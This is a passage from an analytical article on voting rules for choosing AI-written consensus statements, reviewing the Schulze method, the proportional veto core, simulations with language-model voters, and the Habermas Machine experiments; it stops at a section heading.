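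Near-duplicates, which most but not all voters rank next to each other, are less safe. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that under the Schulze method with four or more candidates, removing one near-duplicate can make a draft outside the pair win, even if only a tiny share of voters separate the two. In one example with 1,000 voters, 987 rank drafts A and B next to each other. A wins when both are in the pool, but C wins if B is removed, and D wins if A is removed.

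This failure can't happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the two near-duplicates then loses and can safely be removed, but the organisers have to remove the right one. Suppose the five residents have drafts at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.57. Four of them rank the first two next to each other, and 0.45 wins. If the organisers treat 0.40 and 0.45 as duplicates and delete 0.45, the winner becomes 0.57 and the charge rises from €4.50 to €5.70.

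Delemazure also analysed 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine's experiments. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. At least two statements were exact clones in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% expected from random rankings. One explanation is that the model wrote all four statements from the same opinions. In many votes, the participants also ranked the statements in much the same order.

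He then looked at pairs that all but one of the five people ranked next to each other. Under Ranked Pairs, which he expects to behave much like the Schulze method, removing either statement would not affect the result for 83% of these pairs, compared with 73% under plurality. In 95% of the votes, no losing statement affected the Ranked Pairs winner, compared with 74% under plurality. Near-duplicates are therefore a weakness of these methods, but probably a small one in pools of this size.

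A more basic objection is that ignoring duplicates can discard useful information. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* describes a generator that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under the Schulze method, just as it would against a single neutral statement. The paper argues that the insult's rarity should count against it, and therefore proposes a standard that accounts for how often the generator writes each kind of draft.

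### The proportional veto core

Their standard extends Hervé Moulin's 1981 idea that each group of voters can block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A coalition of *t* out of *n* voters blocks a draft if all its members prefer every draft in some set to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − *t*/*n* + *ε* of the generator's output. The *ε*-proportional veto core contains every draft that no coalition can block. With *ε* = 0, a coalition of 30% of voters can block a draft if its members all prefer the same set of drafts to it and that set makes up more than 70% of the output.

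A larger *ε* makes blocking harder. A draft's critical *ε* is the smallest *ε* at which it belongs to the core, and a draft with a lower critical *ε* is better common ground. Some slack is necessary because the core can be empty at *ε* = 0 when there are infinitely many possible drafts. For example, if everyone prefers each draft in an endless list to the one before it, the whole group blocks every draft.

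With any positive *ε*, the core always accounts for at least a share *ε* of the generator's output. Suppose the *n* voters take turns striking out the drafts they like least, each removing a share (1 − *ε*)/*n* of the output, so that a share *ε* survives. Suppose also that a coalition of *t* voters could block one of the surviving drafts. Its members struck out only drafts they liked no better than the survivor, so they struck out none of the drafts they all prefer to it. But the remaining drafts make up less than *t*/*n* − *ε* of the output, and the coalition struck out at least that much. This is a contradiction, so every surviving draft is in the core.

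Each new draft therefore has a probability of at least *ε* of being in the core, and the probability that *k* drafts are all outside it is at most (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With *ε* = 0.05, 60 drafts are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is in the core. The number required grows in proportion to 1/*ε*.

Identifying a member of the core is harder and takes about 1/*ε*² drafts. Suppose half the voters prefer draft X, half prefer draft Y, and the generator writes only these two. If X makes up slightly more than 0.5 + *ε* of the output, X's supporters can block Y, and only X is in the core. The reverse holds if Y is that common. With *ε* = 0.05, choosing correctly requires distinguishing a generator that writes X about 55% of the time from one that writes it about 45% of the time. The random error in an estimate of X's share shrinks with the square root of the number of drafts, so halving *ε* requires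 four times as many.

The researchers also give a simple procedure that achieves this rate. The generator writes a large batch of drafts, and randomly chosen voters take turns striking out their least favourite of those remaining until one is left. The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the number of voters. For *ε* = 0.05 and 95% confidence, however, their formula requires about 48,000 drafts and almost as many strikes, far more than human voters could realistically make. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the researchers' own simulations use samples of only 20 drafts.

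### How the core depends on the generator

In the divided group described earlier, 51% of residents want no charge and 49% want €10. Suppose the generator spreads its drafts evenly from 0 to 1. The 51% prefer every draft below *x* to a draft at *x*, so they block it if *x* is more than 0.49. The 49% prefer every draft above *x*, which make up 1 − *x* of the output, so they block it if *x* is less than 0.49. Only the draft at 0.49, a charge of €4.90, is in the core at *ε* = 0. If two residents in every hundred switch from wanting no charge to wanting €10, the core moves only to 0.51, while the Condorcet winner jumps from 0 to 1.

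This compromise depends on where the generator's drafts fall. The table gives the core at *ε* = 0 and the Condorcet winner when there are many drafts.

| Position of the drafts | Divided group: Condorcet winner | Divided group: core | Five residents: Condorcet winner | Five residents: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Evenly from 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.796 | 0.6 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
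| At a random resident's own position | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 |

When the drafts cover the whole line, the five residents' core includes the median, so the two standards are compatible. They conflict when the generator is biased. If it writes only between 0.6 and 1, the draft at 0.6 is the closest to the median, but the resident at 0.9 can block it alone because that resident prefers all the other drafts. If the generator instead writes a tenth of its drafts across the whole line and the rest between 0.6 and 1, 95% of them are above €5, so this resident can still veto €5, although a Condorcet-consistent rule would elect it.

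The third row raises a problem for the claim that the core protects minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* suggests generating drafts as in its experiments, by drawing a random voter and prompting a language model to write from that person's perspective. With this method, 51% of the drafts in the divided group would propose no charge. The majority could block everything else, so the core would be the majority's position. The €4.90 compromise comes from a generator that writes many drafts for middle positions that are nobody's favourite.

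The researchers say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model fine-tuned for neutrality or a base model, which has not had the training that turns it into a chatbot and seems to be more politically moderate. Whoever chooses the generator in effect decides how much veto power each group has.

### Too majoritarian and too bland

The same researchers call the Schulze method inherently majoritarian because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They object to whose position wins, so their criticism and the complaint that voting produces bland statements can both be true.

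A winning statement can be both one-sided and vague. Suppose the divided group votes between "The charge should be €5" and "Any charge should be below €3". The second wins by 51% to 49%, whether voters judge it by its best, average or worst reading. It gives the minority nothing and doesn't settle whether there should be a charge at all.

A veto for minorities could make statements less majoritarian but blander. Suppose the generator writes equal numbers of three drafts: no charge, a €10 charge, and "The city should consider a charge", which everyone ranks second. The Schulze method elects no charge, the majority's favourite. With a veto, each side can block the other's favourite because it prefers the other two-thirds of the drafts. Neither side can block the vague statement, so it is the only draft in the core.

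An admission rule would exclude that draft. If the generator then wrote only "no charge" and "€10", in equal numbers, the majority could block "€10" but the minority could block nothing, so the core would again be the majority's position. If the generator also wrote "€5" as often as the other two, and everyone ranked it second, only "€5" would be in the core. Together, the veto and the admission rule can therefore produce a precise compromise, but only if the generator writes one often enough.

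## Simulations with language models as voters and writers

Real drafts rarely fall along a single line, so researchers have also simulated votes on actual text, with language models as the voters, the writers or both. These simulations mostly measure how acceptable the winning statement is. They don't measure where it falls on an issue or how much it commits the group to, so they give only indirect evidence that drafts converge on the median voter or on vague wording.

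### A hundred simulated voters

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, which proposed the veto-core standard, also tested it on six topics, three polarising and three less so. For each run, the researchers drew 100 adults from a set of synthetic personas, which are invented profiles with traits such as age, job, religion and political views. GPT-5 mini wrote one statement on behalf of each persona, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view.

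Each voting rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical ε from the full set of rankings, where a lower value means better common ground. The table gives the averages, including some for statements that the model wrote without a vote.

| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Healthcare | Electoral College | Environment | Policing | Trust in institutions |
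|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0233 | 0.0086 | 0.0133 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0460 | 0.0142 | 0.0268 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | 0.0103 | 0.0072 |
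| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.0093 | 0.0085 | 0.0045 | 0.0200 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0090 | 0.0108 | 0.0168 | 0.0128 | 0.0238 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 | 0.0095 |

Veto by consumption always picks from the veto core of the sample, so its top score on this measure is expected. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random on every topic. With 20 drafts and 20 voters, a statement can win a plurality vote with a few first-place votes, even if most other voters rank it near the bottom. The five voting rules came out in the same order on ballots cast by real people, including those from the Habermas Machine's experiments and from Polish local elections.

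The Schulze method did much better here than its reputation as a majoritarian method would lead one to expect. Its average critical ε on abortion was about 0.011. By comparison, in the earlier group with 51% of residents at one end of the line and 49% at the other, the Condorcet winner has a critical ε of 0.49 if drafts are spread evenly, because the 49% prefer every other draft to it.

The prompt probably explains much of this difference. Every persona had to write a "bridging statement" meant to find common ground, so the pool consisted of attempted compromises before anybody voted. Even on abortion, 58% of randomly chosen statements had a critical ε below 0.01. A majority can't elect an extreme statement if the pool doesn't contain one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the Schulze method would treat a pool of openly partisan drafts, or about whether voting adds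 to the centrism that the prompt already requires.

### Compromises written without a vote

On abortion, a model given only the topic did about as well as the Schulze method (0.0103 against 0.0108). On the other five topics it did worse than the Schulze method, and on trust in institutions it also did worse than a random statement.

The researchers conclude that compromises written by the model generally beat several standard voting rules, including the Schulze method. Their figures support this mainly for abortion. When given both the statements and the rankings, the model also beat Schulze on policing, but not on the other four topics. Showing it the 20 statements without the rankings made its compromises worse on five of the six topics.

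The researchers also had the model choose an existing statement instead of writing one. Giving it voters' rankings in the prompt was evidently a poor substitute for counting them. On abortion, its choices averaged 0.0038 when it saw only the 20 texts and 0.0143 when it also saw the rankings. When it chose from all 100 statements using 20 voters' rankings, it averaged 0.0593, barely better than chance.

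### A conservative electorate

A model that drafts a good compromise without consulting anybody must have a built-in estimate of the middle position. The researchers suspected that this estimate would be wrong for groups that differ from the general population, so they repeated the test with all-conservative or all-progressive groups of personas.

| Mean critical ε | Abortion, conservatives | Abortion, progressives | Environment, conservatives | Environment, progressives |
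|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0013 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.2775 | 0.0185 | 0.0843 | 0.0035 |
| Model given statements and personas | 0.1065 | 0.0058 | 0.0065 | 0.0018 |
| Random statement from outside the pool | 0.1360 | 0.2205 | 0.0153 | 0.0388 |

For conservatives, the topic-only compromise on abortion was twice as easy to block as a random statement from other personas, but for progressives it was far better than a random one. If the compromise had been at the middle of the whole population, it should have been about equally far from both groups. On these two topics, the model's compromises seem to be closer to progressives. The model may instead caricature conservatives when it simulates voters, since the same model family wrote the compromises and cast the votes.

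The pattern doesn't hold for every topic. On healthcare, the topic-only compromise did slightly better among conservatives than among progressives, and on the Electoral College it did almost equally well with both groups.

A vote can't correct a lean that every draft shares, as with the earlier generator that proposed only charges of €6 or more. Veto by consumption stayed close to zero for conservatives because it chose among statements written on behalf of conservative personas. Telling the model who the voters were helped more than showing it their rankings, but on abortion its compromises were still about 80 times worse than those veto by consumption chose.

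### What perplexity measures

The remaining simulations use other measures of acceptability. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* uses egalitarian perplexity, which counts a statement as acceptable to a person if they might have written something like it.

To calculate it, the researchers give a model the issue and one participant's opinion, and tell it to write a statement reflecting that opinion. They then look up the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of the consensus statement. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means a better fit. The egalitarian version takes the highest perplexity among all participants, so the score depends on the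 person whom the statement fits worst.

The main test used three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. Beam search, which builds a statement token by token and keeps the four most promising versions at each step, averaged 2.87. A search that looked four tokens ahead averaged 4.18. Picking the best of four complete drafts gave 6.35, a simulated Habermas Machine 9.67, and the original Habermas Machine's statements 15.69.

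These figures are biased in favor of the search methods, because both of them, like the best-of-four method, selected text using the same score that the researchers later used to judge it. Llama 3.1 8B also both wrote and scored these methods' statements, while a different model wrote the original Habermas Machine's statements, so a high perplexity for the latter may partly reflect a style unfamiliar to Llama.

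The researchers tested the underlying idea on data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The model's probabilities predicted a person's ratings better when the model was given more of that person's opinion. The researchers describe the correlation as somewhat low even with the full text.

Perplexity may also explain why, in the earlier test with Gemma 2 9B, a method in the style of the Habermas Machine did not clearly improve with larger pools. Majority voting doesn't aim to help the worst-off participant. In the divided group with 51% at 0 and 49% at 1, a single random draft is on average 0.75 away from the participants farthest from it. With 19 drafts, the majority elects the one closest to 0, and this average distance rises to 0.95, so the egalitarian score gets worse even though the vote works as intended.

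The measure could also reward blandness. "The council should weigh the interests of all residents" is fairly predictable after almost any opinion about a driving charge, whereas "The charge should be €5" is surprising after most. Nobody seems to have tested whether statements with low egalitarian perplexity also commit to less, which would be worth checking before using the measure to compare systems.

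The researchers do identify one way in which vague wording could arise during writing, before any vote. When no single next word suits everybody, a search that doesn't look far ahead may pick words that avoid commitment. As an invented example, suppose one resident wants a high charge and another a low one, and the draft so far reads "The charge should be". The next word "high" might have a probability of 50% given the first resident's opinion and 1% given the second's, and "low" the reverse, while "fair" might have 10% for both. A method that protects the worst-off participant one word at a time will write "fair", because its lowest probability is 10% rather than 1%. Looking further ahead can help, because a phrase like "low for residents and high for visitors" starts badly for one person but may end up acceptable to both.

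### Five rounds of revision

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) comes closest to simulating repeated rounds. He built agents for 138 Swiss members of parliament from six parties, based on their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party then worked out a joint statement on each of twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent's position followed the lawmaker's recorded vote and stayed fixed, so any change between rounds comes from the drafts.

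In each of five rounds, a separate model wrote four drafts of up to 200 tokens. Every agent noted what each draft reflected correctly, left out or distorted, and added a one-sentence verdict. The system turned each verdict into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences, ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to agree. The draft with the highest mean rating became that round's statement, and the writer received the comments on it.

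Choosing the draft with the highest mean rating is not Condorcet-consistent. If three agents rate draft A at 4.5 and two rate it at 2, while all five rate draft B at 3.8, A wins head to head by 3–2, but B has the higher mean, 3.8 against 3.5. Mean ratings favour the median position if each agent's ratings fall in proportion to a draft's distance from the agent's own position, but they favour the average position if ratings fall with the square of that distance. In the group divided 51% to 49%, the median is no charge and the average is a charge of €4.90.

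Also unlike the earlier model of repeated rounds, this system doesn't keep the previous winner as a candidate. The winner influences the next four drafts, but the system adopts one of them even if all four are worse.

Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. A draft covers a faction if the faction's mean rating of it is at least 3.75, and its coverage is the share of factions it covers. He compared each draft's coverage with that of the party's official press release on the same proposal. The table gives the number of proposals on which the drafts clearly did better after five rounds. The last column shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches.

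| Party | Proposals with better coverage | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The drafts did better than the press releases in 47 of 62 cases, a good result for short texts compared with full-length ones. But press releases are written to persuade voters and project unity, so covering every faction isn't their main purpose. The agents for the Centre, one of the most successful parties in the table, also matched their lawmakers' speeches rather poorly. When the press releases were rated using speeches instead of the agents' records, the drafts did better in 29 of 42 cases.

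The counts don't show how much the repetition contributed, because they compare the fifth round with a press release, not with the first round. They also don't show what selection contributed, because the coverage figure is an average over all four drafts in a round. Gudiño-Rosero chose this average to separate the writer's performance from the choice between drafts. So the study is evidence that a model given detailed feedback can write statements that most factions recognise, but it leaves open whether picking winners changes those statements.

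In a variant that resembled open entry, every agent wrote its own draft and there was no central writer. Coverage was lower for all three parties tested, but the same averaging makes this result hard to interpret. Drafts written from individual viewpoints would probably lower the average even if the winning draft were excellent.

### An example of the wording

The Swiss study does not measure commitment, but it prints one pair of texts side by side on a proposal for a national climate fund. In its press release, the Centre rejects the fund. It says the proposal would cost 0.5 to 1% of GDP a year, or up to 9.5 billion francs, while the government already spends about 2 billion a year on climate protection and energy. It also names three existing laws that deal with the issue.

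The agents' statement rejects the fund just as plainly. It covers more concerns, including pressure on cantons and local authorities, but cites no figures or specific laws. Instead of the fund, it recommends "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable measures" within the existing budget. Few people would object to any of those adjectives, and together they rule out very few policies.

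In this example, the group's answer to the yes-or-no question stayed firm, but its account of what to do instead became vague. This fits the vagueness claim, but one example can't establish a trend. Some of the detail may be missing simply because the spending figures weren't in the agents' sources, which were a summary of each proposal and older parliamentary records.

Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a statement can score well on coverage by mentioning every faction's worries in a single collective voice, while readers can no longer tell what the factions disagree about. He suggests that future statements give the party's recommendation and then list the remaining disagreements. This format would make it harder to gain approval with vague wording.

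### Merging groups instead of ranking drafts

Simulated groups can also reach a majority without voting on a whole pool of texts. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, start with every agent alone, supporting its own ideal text. A mediator repeatedly picks two neighbouring coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts, weighted by the size of each coalition. (They call this a weighted average, but their formula would have to square the distances to produce one.) In the basic version, an agent accepts if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. In another version, agents sometimes accept even when the compromise isn't closer. The process stops once one coalition contains a majority.

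The researchers ran simulations with points on a plane and with real texts, which they turned into lists of numbers to measure the distances between them. They report that agents converge on a document that a majority supports and that improves on the status quo.

This convergence is weaker than the kind the median voter theorem describes. Suppose the status quo for the five residents is no charge, and the mediator first merges the residents at 0.7 and 0.9 around a charge of €8. It then proposes €7 to this pair and the resident at 0.5. All three prefer €7 to no charge, so they accept, and the process stops because they form a majority. Yet €5 would beat €7 by three votes to two. The agents compared each proposal only with the status quo, not with rival drafts, and which majority formed depended on whom the mediator merged first.

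Distances between texts are also a limited measure of vagueness. "The charge should be €5" and "The charge should be between €3 and €7" share a subject and most of their words, so a general-purpose text encoder would probably place them close together. The mediator could then drift from one to the other with little change in the measured distance.

### Voters and drafts that are too alike

Simulations with language models can produce false agreement among voters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* reports that a model asked to rank all the statements at once often gave almost the same order for very different personas, sometimes simply the order of the list in the prompt. Asking for scores instead didn't reliably help. In one test, all 100 simulated voters had different rankings, but the rankings had a correlation of −0.987 with the order of the list. A vote using these rankings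 would have produced a clear winner almost entirely because of its place in the prompt.

The researchers therefore had the model repeatedly pick its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements from those remaining. This produced 98 different rankings out of 100, and their correlation with list order was only 0.043. When the same model was set to reason more, its new rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 with the old ones, so each simulated voter's preferences still depended partly on that setting.

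Drafts can also be too similar. A language model asked the same question many times tends to repeat its most typical answers, a problem known as mode collapse. When the researchers generated statements without personas, they asked the model for five responses at a time from the unlikely end of its range. They eventually preferred to have each persona write alone, partly because this gave a more interesting spread of statements.

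The earlier arithmetic on pool size assumed that every new draft was an independent attempt. A pool of 20 drafts with only four distinct positions would look more competitive than a pool of four drafts, but the winner's expected distance from the median would still be 0.10, instead of the 0.024 expected with 20 independent drafts. Repeated rounds would have the same problem if each round returned to the same few positions.

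### Simulated voters and vague wording

None of these experiments put a precise draft against a vague version of it. Researchers could easily do this by offering simulated voters a choice between "€5" and "between €3 and €7", reversing the order half the time and varying the width of the range. The results would show whether the voters judge a range by its best, average or worst reading, and how much they dislike vagueness itself.

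Treating the answers as evidence about people would be riskier. In the American survey described earlier, people who disliked risk or were very sure of their own position were less likely to choose a vague candidate. The sample persona in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* is a 72-year-old Catholic nurse. Her description includes personality scores and a hobby of collecting medical equipment, but not her attitude to risk or how firmly she holds her views on the topic. The model has to fill these in, and there is no reason to expect it to get them right.

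The ranking prompts also leave out whether the statement would bind anybody after the vote and who would interpret it. People who distrust the city government might reject "appropriate measures" over these questions, but a simulated voter comparing texts for their fit with a persona's values has little reason to consider them. Numerical ratings can also hide preferences. Gudiño-Rosero avoided asking his agents for numbers because language models tend to give ratings near the middle of the scale, which would make a firm proposal and an evasive one look more similar than they are.

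A simulation would be somewhat more credible if it first reproduced known human results. The American respondents were less willing than the German ones to choose a vague candidate over a precise one at the centre of the same range. If simulated Americans and Germans differed in the same way under the same conditions, their reactions to new wording would be stronger evidence of how people would react. Even then, a match might only show that the model had memorised the published results from its training data.

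On a platform where agents cast the votes, how they respond to vague wording affects the result, whether or not their users would respond the same way. If the agents vote for a statement that promises a "balanced approach", it can win even if no person prefers it.

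## Experiments with human groups: the Habermas Machine

Simulations can't settle how people would vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, October 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 British participants, who ranked the statements themselves. They preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, and its revised statements to its first ones. The researchers didn't measure how much the statements committed the groups to, and each group's statement was revised only once.

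### An election inside an election

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues described the system's forerunner, a generator trained for agreement. It combined the reward model's scores for all the participants into one score, which could weigh everyone equally or count only the least satisfied person. Either way, it treated one person's score as comparable with another's. The Habermas Machine uses only how each person would rank the drafts, so theorems about majority voting can apply to it.

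The system consists of two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from Google DeepMind. The 70-billion-parameter version writes drafts. The 1.4-billion-parameter version is a personalised reward model that scores the drafts for each participant, as the forerunner's reward model did. The developers trained it on earlier participants' rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one statement to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the standard form, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring statement.

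A group of about five people works through one question in roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The generator writes 16 drafts. The reward model predicts each participant's ranking of them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these predictions. The system repeats this step until it has four winners.
3. The participants rate and rank the four statements, and the Schulze method picks the group's winner.
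4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
5. The system uses the critiques to produce four revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank these.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The simulated elections could bring the result much closer to the median voter. With evenly scattered drafts and perfect predictions, the best of the four finalists would be the most central of 64 drafts. By the earlier formula, that draft is 0.008 from the median on average, compared with 0.10 for the best of four unfiltered drafts. But all the drafts come from one model given the same few opinions, and the developers' only step to make the pool diverse was to reject exact repeats. Participants can't add their own drafts. If the reward model's predictions are consistently wrong for some participants, the group may never see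 the statement it would have elected.

The developers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. They found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement, so selection seems to affect how acceptable the statements are. These tests don't show whether selection also makes the statements more central.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. In each round, the other participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements higher in quality and agreed with them more strongly.

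The mediators weren't professionals. Each machine statement was the predicted winner among 16 drafts, so the result doesn't show that the model's first draft would win. The experiment also didn't include critiques or revisions.

Length explains part of the difference. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected participants' rankings and both kinds of rating. Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length statistically and report that people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A longer statement can include more detail or more qualifications, so length is a poor measure of how firmly a statement commits to a position.

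A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They found no significant difference in how well the statements included the minority's view or how fairly they summarised the opinions. These ratings count against the idea that the machine won with empty text. But a clear and informative statement can still be noncommittal, for example if it explains the arguments for and against a driving charge and then recommends "a fair balance".

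### What one revision added

Three more sets of groups, 1,692 people in total, went through the full procedure with critiques. In the final choice, participants preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The preference remained significant after adjustment for length.

This final choice matters because the earlier ranking doesn't compare the revised drafts with the first winner. If each of five members independently had a 66% chance of preferring the revised statement, a majority would still prefer the first statement in about 22% of groups. A system that automatically adopted the latest statement would give those groups the one most of their members liked less.

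People might like a revised statement because they have put more work into it or because they saw it last. To test this, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. They gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques, again after an adjustment for length.

The improvement therefore came at least partly from the information in the critiques. In the earlier model of repeated rounds, the generator learnt nothing and all the improvement came from voting. Here both versions wrote again, and the version with better information did better. Repeatedly voting on new drafts without collecting critiques might produce much less improvement.

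### How much weight minorities received

The researchers also estimated how much the majority's and the minority's opinions influenced each statement. They used Sentence-T5, a text encoder that turns each text into 768 numbers. For each question, they encoded one sentence that agreed with a proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two encodings. They then placed every opinion and group statement on this line.

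The positions of people's written opinions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the views they reported on a rating scale, so the line reflects a good deal of what people think, but with considerable error. On this measure, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the group members' opinions.

The researchers then modelled each statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's opinions. The minority made up 29% of the members on average, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. This weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision responds to those critiques.

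Proportional weight puts a statement at the average of the members' opinions, which may be far from the median. The table shows two invented groups of five, each with a minority of two who want a charge below €5. For each group, it gives the position of a statement that gives the minority its proportional weight (0.40) and of one that gives it 0.07 more, the same increase as in the experiments.

| Charges that members want | Median | Proportional weight | After the increase |
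|---|---|---|---|
| €2, €2, €8, €8, €8 | €8 | €5.60 | €5.18 |
| €3, €4, €5.50, €9, €10 | €5.50 | €6.30 | €5.97 |

In the first group, the median voter theorem predicts that a draft at €8 would win if the pool contained one. The proportional statement is well below €8, and the revision moves it further away. In the second group, the median member is only just on the majority's side, so the revision brings the statement closer to the median. A median-voter account could therefore fit the published weights if many groups resembled the second one, but not if most had two distinct camps.

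If all of the minority (29% of members) preferred the revised statement in the final choices, about half of the majority must also have preferred it to reach the overall figure of 66%. This calculation is rough because the 66% includes rounds without initial disagreement. In a group with two camps, a majority that cared only about position would reject a move towards the minority. Either many groups had a moderate median member, or participants valued something other than position, such as better reasons.

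Researchers could decide between these explanations by comparing how far winning and losing drafts were from their group's median opinion. Tessler and colleagues recorded whether statements fell on the majority's side of the median, but they used this to study whether such statements changed people's minds, and found no significant relationship. The weights could come mainly from a generator that blends all the opinions it reads, with voting adding little. Critics who call the Schulze method too majoritarian still have to explain why minorities had proportional influence here.

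### Concessions or wider wording

The extra weight for minorities could mean that the majority gave something up, or that the statement became broad enough to cover both sides. Suppose the first statement proposes a charge of €8. Changing it to "The charge should be €6" would be a concession to opponents. Changing it to "The charge should be €8, although some residents worry about the cost" would only mention their objection. "Any charge should be fair to drivers and residents" is broad enough for both sides to accept. All three revisions might move the text towards the middle of the embedding line, so the extra weight doesn't show which kind of revision was made.

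One collective statement from the experiments firmly supports reducing the number of people in prison and calls for fewer prison sentences and more community punishment. It also includes the sentence "There may be a need to build more prisons to reduce overcrowding". People who want more prisons can read this as a concession, but "may" leaves the question open, and the statement gives no target for the prison population.

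Participants' own reports don't settle the matter either. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. If everybody answered both questions, at least 27% of responses must have said both. Broad wording would produce this result, but so would a well-written statement in a group that agreed from the start, and about 23% of rounds began without disagreement.

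### A measure of ambiguity

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), including Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's lead developers, tested more directly whether ambiguous statements win support in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They define ambiguity as disagreement about what a text implies in concrete cases. A varied panel of raters judges whether each case is compatible with the statement and whether it contradicts the statement, and the measure combines the two answers into one judgement. If *x* is the average judgement of a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The statement's ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all cases.

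Suppose the statement calls for a fair driving charge and the case is a charge of €8 with an exemption for taxis. If 27 of 30 raters firmly consider the case compatible with the statement and the other three firmly don't, the disagreement is 0.36. If the raters split 15 to 15, or if every rater is undecided, it is 1.

The researchers scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly for ambiguity, using 60 cases and 30 simulated raters for each question. In groups whose members had initially disagreed, more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreement changed only modestly. So ambiguity seems to have reduced supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

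The same team found a similar result for statements that people had written themselves on Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on each other's short proposals. They measured each statement's support in whichever of the two main opinion groups liked it less. In four conversations, about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements didn't reliably get more support by this measure. In the conversation about energy, they tended to get less.

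These results are evidence against the idea that vague wording helps statements win, but they have several weaknesses:

- **No comparison within a pool.** The researchers compared winning statements from different groups. A group with hard-to-reconcile opinions may get both an ambiguous statement and low enthusiasm, in which case a clearer statement might have done even worse.
- **Simulated raters.** On 20 university speech policies, scores from simulated raters had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores from people. Nobody has checked them against people for the Habermas Machine's statements. One simulated rater for the British prison question was a homeowner in Michigan.
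- **Uncertain winners.** The public data don't identify the winning statements, so the team chose those with the best average rank. This is the Borda count's criterion, and it may occasionally pick a different statement from the Schulze method.

The study measures ambiguity but not low commitment, which is another kind of vagueness. "The charge should be between €1 and €9" commits the group to very little, but it would score as unambiguous because raters would easily agree on which charges it allows. "Drivers should pay their fair share" would score as highly ambiguous, even though each reader might take it to rule out a great deal.

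The public data contain 2,693 statements from the assembly, including the losing ones. Researchers could use them to test whether voters choose vaguer statements than the ones they reject, and whether revised statements are vaguer than initial ones. These tests couldn't show what happens over many rounds, though. A second revision might raise the minority's weight further, or the majority might object and bring it back down.

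### The groups changed too

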